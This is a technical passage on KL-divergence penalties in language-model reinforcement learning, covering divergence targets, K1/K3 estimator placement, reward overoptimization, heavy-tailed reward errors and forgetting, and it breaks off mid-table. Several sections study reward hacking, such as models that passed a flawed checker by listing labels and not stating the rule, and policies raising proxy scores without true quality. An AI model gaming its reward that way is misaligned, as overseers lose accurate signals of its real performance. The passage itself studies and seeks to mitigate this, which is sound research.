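Instead of penalising distance from the reference model, a developer can choose a target and train the policy to match it. For verifiable rewards the filtered model is a natural target, but reverse KL cannot measure the distance to it. Dymetman notes that KL(policy || filtered model) is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong answer any probability, which includes every ordinary language model. The forward KL is finite and splits into two parts:

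KL(filtered model || policy) = log (1 / accuracy) + KL(filtered model || policy's correct responses)

The last term compares the filtered model with the policy restricted to its correct responses. In the five-response example, the forward KL is 0.07 nats for the broad policy with 93% accuracy and 0.91 nats for the narrow policy with 98% accuracy. The narrow policy is much worse by forward KL, although it scored higher under the penalised objective at β = 0.05.

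But forward KL penalizes errors only lightly. In Dymetman's three-token experiment, the policy with the lowest forward KL was correct only 39% of the time. Its divergence was about 1.02 nats, and errors accounted for log(1/0.39), or 0.94, of that, so among its correct answers it matched the filtered model very closely.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of divergences to set the balance between accuracy and coverage. For α between 0 and 1, and with p for the filtered model, the α-divergence is

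D_α = (1 − Σ π(y)^α p(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α))

This divergence approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1, and it stays finite in between even when the policy makes errors. At α = 0.5, the broad policy in the example has a divergence of 0.14 and the narrow one 0.76. At α = 0.99, the values are 7.0 and 2.6, so the narrow policy is now closer to the target. In experiments on proving theorems in the proof language Lean, the method of Kruszewski and colleagues covered more problems than all earlier methods. Changing α trades this coverage against precision, so a developer can choose α according to how many attempts a user will make.

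Other methods weight responses by reward instead of discarding the wrong ones. *FlowRL* (2025) trains the policy to match a reward-weighted distribution, learning the target's normalising constant along with the policy. It reports average gains on mathematics of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that FlowRL still minimises a reverse KL and so remains mode-seeking. This objection is fair when the policy cannot match its target. Minimising a reverse KL also gives FlowRL the same optimum as a suitable entropy- or KL-penalised objective, so its gains must come from the choice of target or from how it trains the policy.

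*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes DMPO, which is meant to approximate forward KL within a group of sampled responses. The target gives each response in the group a share proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is now a temperature. DMPO computes each response's average log-probability per token, turns these averages into shares with a softmax, and adds the mean squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss. On hard optimisation problems such as route planning, DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of closeness to the best known solutions, against 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. Accuracy on mathematics rose by 2.0%.

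These results show better solutions, but they don't establish that DMPO preserves variety. Averaging over tokens hides large differences in the probability of whole responses. If two 500-token responses have average log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.4, the first is e¹⁰⁰ times as probable, but the softmax gives them shares of 55% and 45%. With softmax shares, forward KL has bounded gradients, since the gradient for each average log-probability is the policy's share minus the target's. The researchers chose squared error because they feared that forward KL's gradients would be unlimited. But squared error has almost no gradient for a response whose share is near zero, which is where a mass-covering loss should act most strongly. DMPO also samples each group of responses from the current policy, so it cannot recover a method that the policy has stopped using.

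Huang and colleagues address this last problem by prompting for different solution methods. For each training problem, another model suggests four methods, and the policy writes a group of answers for each. A forward KL from an even distribution over the four methods then penalises any method whose correct answers gain probability faster than the others', relative to the starting model. Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition problems, compared with 43.3% for the best of the standard baselines. The suggested methods alone brought little or no improvement, so most of the gain depended on keeping the methods balanced during training.

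## Computing the penalty from samples

No program can compute the response-level KL exactly, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ different 100-token responses. Training programs instead estimate the divergence from the responses they already sample for the reward. An estimate that is right on average can still push the policy the wrong way or have no systematic effect on it.

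A program can compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at a single position by summing over the vocabulary. But this requires storing every token's probability under both models, and *EMA Policy Gradient* puts typical vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Most programs therefore use only the two models' probabilities for the token the policy sampled.

### K1 and K3

Let r be the reference model's probability for the drawn token divided by the policy's. The two most common estimators are

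K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

Summing either estimator over all the tokens of a response estimates the response-level KL, by the chain rule. K1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL(policy || reference), so its average is the KL. K3 adds r − 1 to K1. This term averages zero because the policy draws each token with probability π, so the average of r is Σ π × (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1.

The table compares them for a reference model that chooses evenly between tokens A and B.

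| Policy | Estimator | If it draws A | If it draws B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | K1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.020 | 0.199 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | K3 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | K1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | K3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

When the two models are close, log r is nearly equal to r − 1, so the added term cancels most of the variation in K1. K3 is also never negative, just like the KL divergence itself. At (0.9, 0.1) K3 no longer has lower variance than K1, and when the models are further apart its variance can be much higher. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it one in a million, K1 is −13 and K3 is about 500,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that applying K3 to whole responses produced rare,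 extreme spikes that derailed training.

### From an estimate to a gradient

Training follows the gradient of the KL, and a change in the weights affects the average of an estimator K in two ways. It changes the value of K for each token, and it changes how often the policy draws that token. The gradient therefore has two terms:

∇ average(K) = average(∇K) + average(K ∇log π)

Differentiating K as part of the loss gives only the first term of the gradient, while subtracting K from the reward as a fixed number gives only the second. Early RLHF systems put K1 in the reward, and GRPO put K3 in the loss. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that an unbiased estimate of the KL does not guarantee an unbiased gradient, whether the estimate is in the loss or the reward.

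For K1 in the loss, the reference model is frozen, so ∇K1 = ∇log π. Its average is

Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇ Σ π = ∇1 = 0

Using K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty. Because the first term is zero, the second term is the entire gradient, so using K1 in the reward is correct.

For K3 in the loss, the derivative is (1 − r) ∇log π. The part without r averages zero again, which leaves

−Σ π r ∇log π = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇ KL(reference || policy)

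This is the gradient of the forward KL at that token, although the penalty is supposed to be a reverse KL. Putting K3 in the reward instead gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

The next table shows all four placements for the tokens A and B. The gradient is with respect to A's softmax score minus B's, so a positive number means the penalty pulls the policy back towards an even split.

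| Placement | Gradient it follows on average | At (0.6, 0.4) | At (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | reverse KL | 0.097 | 0.198 |
| K1 in loss | none | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in reward | reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.003 | −0.202 |
| K3 in loss | forward KL | 0.100 | 0.400 |

Using K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model. K3 is positive for both tokens and largest for B, which the policy already samples less often than the reference model does, so subtracting K3 from the reward makes B even rarer. K1 is negative for B, so subtracting it raises the reward for drawing B.

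Using K3 in the loss does pull the policy back toward the reference model, but Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. Multiplying the added term r − 1 by any constant c keeps the estimate correct on average but makes the gradient c times as large. In their simulations with 100 possible responses, training with K3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum instead of the target distribution of the reverse-KL objective. For long texts, even the forward-KL interpretation is only approximate, because the policy, not the reference model, generates the preceding tokens.

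One way to correct K3 is to put it in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms and gives −0.202 + 0.400 = 0.198 in the example. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, instead multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, and differentiates the product. On fresh samples this ratio equals 1, but its derivative supplies the missing term. The factor multiplying ∇log π for each token then becomes −log r, the same as for K1 in the reward. For the one-in-a-million token, the factor's size falls from about 500,000 to 13. According to the report, such large factors had made updates noisy and training unstable.

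A third estimator, K2, is half the square of log r. Its average is wrong (0.285 instead of 0.368 at (0.9, 0.1)), but using it in the loss gives the correct reverse-KL gradient for a single token.

### Training with each placement

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four placements on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, using β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used RLOO, sampled five responses per problem and updated each model only on responses it had just generated.

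K3 in the reward led to a partial or complete collapse in accuracy (not mode collapse) at every β in both models. Shah and colleagues attribute this to high bias and variance, and the reversed sign in the two-token example offers a more specific explanation. K1 in the loss should have matched training without a penalty, and some Qwen runs did. The other Qwen runs and every Llama run except the one at β = 0.1 became unstable, probably because of the added noise. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were stable.

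The researchers then compared the two stable placements on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored higher on every test. The average relative gains over K3 in the loss were:

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Another test on Qwen supports the view that the gradient matters more than the estimator. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss beat using it in the loss alone, and gave the best science scores of all the placements.

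However, the two penalties differ in strength at the same β. At (0.9, 0.1), K3 in the loss gives a gradient twice as large as K1 in the reward. Smaller β values gave higher scores under both placements, so K1 may have scored better partly because its penalty was weaker. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH and plotted reward against KL divergence. The correct gradient and K3 in the loss gave similar curves. The policy stayed close to the reference model in those runs, and forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the two models are close.

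Higher scores also don't show that K1 in the reward preserves more variety. Shah and colleagues found that K3 in the loss gave higher entropy and a lower forward KL from the reference model than K1 in the reward. They write that these differences do not explain the gap in accuracy, and they did not measure variety among correct answers.

### Training on older samples

Large training systems often generate responses on some machines while updating the policy on others, so the responses used in an update come from a slightly older policy. All four placements, including K1 in the reward, then give biased gradients because the samples no longer follow the current policy's probabilities.

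Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, at three levels of delay, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at one level. Training was stable with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. It was unstable with K1 in the loss, with K3 in the reward, and with no penalty. In the MATH runs, K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss on every evaluation.

Whether a penalty helps depends on the training set-up. In a separate experiment with fresh samples, a model trained to predict the inputs or outputs of computer programs did best without a penalty. With old samples, even a biased penalty can help by limiting how far the policy moves.

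### Whole responses or single tokens

K1 in the reward is a response-level penalty, which counts the divergence of later tokens against each token, while K3 in the loss is a token-level one. The gradient of the response-level KL multiplies ∇log π for the token at position t by

Σ_{s ≥ t} log (π(y_s) / π_ref(y_s))

where each probability depends on the text before that token. A token-level penalty keeps only the term for position t. Tang and Munos therefore describe token-level losses as giving, at best, part of the response-level gradient.

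In the earlier example, the policy opens with A 90% of the time, and the two models agree after A but differ by 2 nats after B. The token-level gradient is 0.198, which pushes the policy to use B more often. Each extra B would add 2 nats to the penalty later in the response, so the response-level gradient is only 0.198 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.018. The response-level penalty will therefore do little to restore B until the policy's text after B moves closer to the reference model's.

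When Shah and colleagues compared the two stable placements, they changed both the direction of the KL and its level. They left out K2, which would have separated these effects if used in a token-level loss.

Tang and Munos did separate them in an experiment where the only goal was to bring an 8-billion-parameter model close to a 70-billion-parameter one. Using K3 in the loss barely reduced the reverse KL. A correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the response-level gradient reduced it faster, especially with methods that lower the noise.

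*EMA Policy Gradient* argues for token-level penalties in long reasoning, where the response-level sum includes many later tokens and the rewards are reliable. In its experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search engine averaged 10.6% on seven test sets with WARP, which uses a response-level penalty, and 31.2% with GRPO. This is weak evidence for token-level penalties, because it compares two whole training methods.

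The same paper gives better evidence that noise matters. Its estimator computes the KL exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and samples one more token to estimate the rest. With a reference model that slowly follows the policy, replacing K3 with this estimate of the forward KL raised the average score from 34.8% to 42.3%. Using K3 in the loss already gives the forward-KL gradient on average, so the gain probably comes from lower noise.

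*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, recommends putting the KL in the reward until software libraries include the corrected K3. This suits RLOO but can go wrong in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every response in a group is correct, the penalised rewards differ only by β times their KL estimates. The division then cancels β, so a penalty strength of 0.001 produces the same update as a strength of 1. Yao and colleagues show more generally that this placement changes GRPO's objective, and they observed collapse in their own runs with it. They instead normalise the task reward first, then subtract at each token β times the sum of the log ratios from that token onwards.

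### Different levels, different targets

Choosing a response-level or token-level penalty can also change which distribution training aims for. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* analyses this for methods that have no separate reference model and instead penalise divergence from the sampler, the older copy of the policy that generated the responses. The response-level target is the one derived earlier, with the sampler as π_ref. The token-level target multiplies each token's probability by exp(A/β) and normalises at every token, where A is how much that token raises the expected reward if the sampler generates the rest of the response.

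Suppose the sampler chooses evenly between two methods, and the first always succeeds while the second succeeds half the time. Correct answers then use the first method rather than the second with odds of 2 to 1. The response-level target keeps those odds at any β. In the token-level target, the expected reward is 1 after choosing the first method and 0.5 after choosing the second. At β = 0.1, this gap makes the first method e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the second. The target also removes nearly all the errors from the second method, but that method appears in less than 1% of responses. At β = 1, the token-level target gives correct answers odds of only about 2.3 to 1 in favor of the first method.

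The token-level target thus penalises a method for mistakes that the same update would remove. The paper shows that, for ordinary text generation, replacing the expected future reward with β log average(exp(reward/β)) avoids this. At β = 0.1, this value is 0.93 after the second method, and the odds return to 2 to 1. But training then needs the value after every token, and the final reward of one response does not provide it.

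The response-level version needs a normalising constant for each prompt, usually estimated from several responses. With only one response, the group average equals that response's own value, so subtracting it leaves zero and the model learns nothing. The ordinary token-level version can learn from a single response, which saves a lot of computing when an agent's task takes minutes. It also needs the KL between the sampler and the current policy at each token, which can be estimated by drawing extra tokens from the sampler. These draws must be independent of the response, because reusing the response's own token cancels the learning signal.

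The paper proves these results but reports no training experiments. In practice, training takes many small steps, and the sampler may become more reliable at the second method before the first displaces it.

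## Whether the penalty protects against flawed rewards

A policy can exploit a flawed reward without collapsing. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes how some models trained to infer a general rule from labelled examples learned to list each example's label instead. The automatic check accepted the lists because it tested only the labels. Since a list can be ordered and worded in many ways, such a policy could write a different response every time without ever stating the rule.

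A policy's responses can also become less varied while their quality appears to rise. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story writers on the preferences of small judge models and used a larger judge to rate the stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated checkpoint opened with the same line. The larger judge was trained on Reddit votes, so its ratings don't prove that people would like the stories.

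The KL penalty is partly meant to keep the policy's responses close to those the reward model was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a reward model's accuracy on those responses does not guarantee its accuracy on an optimised policy's responses. Whether staying close is enough to protect against flawed rewards depends on the reward model's errors.

### Measuring overoptimization with a gold model

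To observe overoptimization, researchers must measure true quality throughout training, which is expensive with human labellers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

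They optimised with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, they computed the KL divergence from the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

Let d be the square root of KL(policy || initial model), and let a and b be constants fitted separately for each method. The gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

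Best-of-n: d (a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to 10 nats. They note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

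Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so gold scores peaked higher and fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit the other.

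One example from the experiment shows the proxy's errors, and perhaps the gold model's too. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and scored higher on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model, so it misses any errors the gold model makes about what people want.

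### A penalty that acted like early stopping

In separate runs, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the initial model. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, and stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence gave about the same gold score.

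The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence. This agrees with the theory, because the target distribution has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same KL divergence from the reference model. But the gold score did not measurably improve, so the gap between the two scores grew. For this reason, the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments.

They cautioned that this result could be especially sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version, which slows the growth of the KL divergence even without an explicit penalty. They did not know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

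When Gao presented the paper on a forum, posting as leogao, one reader pointed out that the penalised and early-stopped runs must have learned different policies if their proxy scores differ while their gold scores agree. Gao guessed that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and that the extra steps have some odd effect. When asked whether the equivalence had been quantified, Gao replied that the gold curves simply overlapped. The overlap had also appeared in other environments, but not always under other training settings.

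Another reader asked how far apart the two kinds of policy were and how much entropy they had lost, but Gao had no data to hand on either question. The finding therefore provides evidence about flawed rewards but little about collapse.

Early stopping and a penalty both require someone to know roughly where true quality peaks. Stopping too soon leaves quality below that peak. In an online form of DPO, Raychev and colleagues got their highest gold ratings with the smallest of five β values, which is the weakest penalty.

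### KL budgets and preference data

A proxy trained on more comparisons should be safe to optimise further. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt, and the developer has M comparisons. No policy that learns from these comparisons and stays within K nats of a reference policy chosen without knowledge of the rewards can raise the average true reward by more than

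σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K holds because moving the average of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires a KL of at least g²/2 nats, which accounts for the square root of KL in the earlier curves. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. It can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

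If p is 0.01, 30,000 comparisons support a budget of at most 6.4 nats and a gain of at most 3.6σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the limits are 8.7 nats and 4.2σ, so ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats to the useful budget. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K near log(pM) because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

They also proved that a well-chosen set of comparisons and a suitable proxy can achieve a gain of about

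σ √(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))})

when both terms in the minimum are large. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second term is only 2.0 nats, which gives a gain of 2.0σ. The guaranteed gain is thus about half the upper limit in this case, and even that is optimistic because 2.0 nats is small for a formula that assumes large values. In practice nobody knows p, so the rule is better at showing how a budget should grow than at setting its size.

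The theory explains why gains stop, but not why quality falls. Its ideal proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, a larger budget never lowers the average true reward, so a decline requires a proxy with systematic errors.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results rule out fast growth, but √(log M) and log M fitted almost equally well. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better than all three alternatives.

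Gold scores for individual prompts were not normally distributed, so the formula worked somewhat outside its assumptions. But these experiments tested how the peak gain grows with data and did not directly test the rule for K. They also used best-of-n and reweighted samples instead of training a policy, and had no human labels.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal distribution matters in this argument because it makes extreme rewards very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when extreme rewards are more common. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every decaying exponential, as 1/x³ does. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

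Their theorem assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed over the reference model's responses and has a finite average. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that each step appends the chosen token, as in ordinary text generation. Then, for any reward level and any positive KL budget, some policy within the budget has a higher average proxy reward than that level. If true quality is light-tailed, a small enough KL divergence keeps its average close to the reference model's, so the policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no improvement in quality. This result does not require the proxy's error to be independent of true quality.

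Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference model, for t of at least 1. A policy raises the total probability of responses with errors above t to 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities within that group or among the other responses. The responses in the group have an average error of 1.5t, so they add about 15 points to the average reward for any large t. The last column gives the Rényi divergence of order 2, which for a policy π is log Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y).

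| t | Share above t, reference | Share above t, policy | Rise in average reward | KL(policy \|\| reference), nats | Rényi divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 | 13.8 |

The KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain stays at 15 points. Replacing 10 with a larger number gives a larger gain, so the penalised objective has no maximum at any β, and the normalising constant Z in the formula for the target distribution is infinite. This does not happen when the error has a light tail. If the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the same change raises the average reward by 10 points and the KL divergence by about 10 nats at every large t.

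The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. On-policy training can reinforce only the responses it samples, and it won't sample one that occurs once in a trillion attempts. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier forum post on the theorem, objected that extreme rewards would also be easy to spot as outliers during training. The post's writer had called it impossible to tell such a policy from the reference model by watching its actions, and changed "impossible" to "difficult". The writer was more worried about future training methods whose rewards people cannot inspect.

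Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores were close to normally distributed. Its scores on random tokens were ambiguous, while the smaller model's looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found nothing dangerous, since a policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The researchers did not search all possible texts, but these measurements suggest that heavy tails are not the main problem with current reward models.

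Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore made the tails heavy on purpose in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They raised the size of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10, which keeps the ranking of responses but makes extreme scores much larger. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, it usually rose and levelled off. As the table shows, a Rényi penalty becomes large when a very rare response becomes much more common. But the researchers used β = 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

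A simpler remedy is to cap the reward, since a bounded reward cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap distorts the goal when the true value is heavy-tailed, as with profits from trading shares. Verifiable rewards of 0 or 1 are already bounded, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the target's average true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, if true quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2, average true quality under the target is 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1. Four fifths of the gain in proxy reward comes from error, and the rest comes from true quality.

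This result depends on the error being independent of true quality. If the same error affects only middling responses, whose true quality lies between −1 and 1, the proxy is still right on average at every level of quality. But the target's average true quality is only 0.46 at β = 1 and 0.89 at β = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as β shrinks, because the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues devised this example for a rule that keeps only responses above a proxy threshold. They give the limit of average quality as 0, but it is 1 for that rule too.

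Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that a proxy may learn to favour long answers because longer answers were better in its training data, and then reward length beyond the point where it helps. Optimisation then selects responses where this error is large. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall even though open reward models look light-tailed. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails.

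A judge that is more accurate on average may still make these errors. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that wrote out their reasoning with judges that answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories at every size tested, but policies trained with the direct judges received higher ratings from the gold model in seven of eight comparisons. The gold model also answered directly, so it may have shared some of the direct judges' preferences.

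### What a KL budget can guarantee

A KL budget limits how much average true quality can change, provided the quality of the reference model's responses has a light-tailed distribution. If that distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, the average under a policy K nats away lies within σ√(2K) of the reference average. At 0.02 nats, the average can move by at most 0.2σ, so training can do little harm or good. At 10 nats, it can move by up to 4.5σ, so a typical response could be worse than almost anything the reference model writes.

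The budget also limits how often the policy can produce failures that are rare under the reference model. If the reference model exploits the reward once in a thousand responses, a policy within 0.5 nats of it can do so at most 13% of the time. At 6.9 nats, the policy can do so every time. A budget for long responses can exceed this, as in the earlier example of 25 nats over 500 tokens.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it does not distinguish good changes from bad ones within that limit. Moya and colleagues prove this for checkers that accept every correct response and some wrong ones. If two responses both pass, the training record is the same whichever of them is wrong, so a method that uses only this record must make the same update in both cases. An update that makes the wrong response rarer in one case makes the correct response rarer in the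 other. No such method can therefore guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses, although it may succeed on particular tasks. A penalty can also do harm if the policy has learned to prefer the correct response more strongly than the reference model does, because it then pulls the policy back towards the error.

Developers can also reset the reference model during training, or steer the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward, as in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Neither method adds labels that show which accepted answers are wrong. Moya and colleagues get those labels by auditing some of the responses the checker accepts. They use the labels to estimate which changes to the policy would make accepted errors rarer, and correct the policy accordingly, leaving out the part of the correction that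 would alter the growth in acceptance. In their language-model experiment, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall.

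## Task gains against retained general ability

A KL penalty can limit forgetting, such as when a model trained on chemistry questions gets worse at programming, but it can also limit what the model learns.

### The frontier of gain and retention

Each trained model has a score on the new task and an average score on unrelated benchmarks. Suppose three models score (70, 62), (65, 60) and (60, 65), with the new task first. The first model beats the second on both scores. The first and third are both reasonable choices, and they form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both scores. A method has a better frontier if its models score higher on the unrelated benchmarks at the same new-task score.

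Comparing how methods trade task gains against retained ability takes more than one run per method, because a model that learns little of the new task usually forgets little too. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own correct answers at two learning rates. The models trained at the lower rate forgot less but scored lower on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

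Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models on the same prompts with different settings. For each method, they kept only the models within two accuracy points of the frontier and fitted a curve through them. Their grid allowed up to 80 combinations of settings for supervised training and 10 for reinforcement learning. Supervised training still did worse, even though its larger grid gave it more chances of a lucky result.

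An average over benchmarks can also hide a serious loss. If one of ten benchmarks falls by 50% and the other nine rise by 5%, the average falls by only 0.5%. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the k largest relative losses and plots the result for every k, from the worst benchmark to the whole set. It compares only methods whose gain on the new task is at least 80% of the median gain from reinforcement learning. In one of its runs, a 2-billion-parameter model reached 99.8% accuracy on medical image questions but lost 67% of its original score on counting objects in pictures.

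### Divergence on the new task as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The supervised runs in mathematics and chemistry used correct answers written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the models on six benchmarks that included general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming.

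With reinforcement learning, the old scores stayed nearly constant as the new-task score rose. Supervised training reached similar new-task scores but lowered the old scores much more, especially in mathematics, where they fell sharply even when the new-task gains were small. The researchers found the same difference between the two methods when they trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can and tested it on opening and closing drawers.

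The researchers found that the best predictor of forgetting under either method was the forward KL divergence, KL(reference || policy), averaged over prompts from the new task. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks. In the language-model experiments, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

A smaller experiment gave a closer fit. A small image classifier first learned to recognise clothes and to label handwritten digits, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so "8" was an acceptable label for a 4. It was then trained further on digits alone, and forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on clothes. Forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, reverse KL 93%, and total variation distance 80%. Measures of change in weights or activations explained only 34% to 58%. The usual reverse-KL penalty therefore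 limits a quantity that predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL did.

To test whether the divergence itself matters, the researchers built an "oracle" set of labels, meant to be as close as possible to the reference model while always being correct. They describe it as minimising KL(reference || labels), which is infinite for fully correct labels. But if a small fixed error rate is allowed, minimising the divergence in either direction keeps the reference model's proportions among correct labels, and the result approaches the filtered model as the error rate goes to zero. Supervised training on the oracle labels retained more general ability than reinforcement learning did. A classifier trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned classifier also matched its teacher's balance of task gain and retention.

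In this experiment, the distribution the model learned mattered more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues did not run the oracle test on language models, and they write that they cannot yet explain why a shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

### Why on-policy training stays close

On-policy training reinforces only responses that the policy already produces. Supervised training can push the model toward a response that the reference model would almost never produce, even when the reference model's own answer is good.

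In the earlier policy gradient example, the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 to the correct answers A and B, and 0.4 to a wrong answer. The table compares ways of reaching 99% accuracy.

| Policy | A | B | Wrong | KL(reference \|\| policy), nats |
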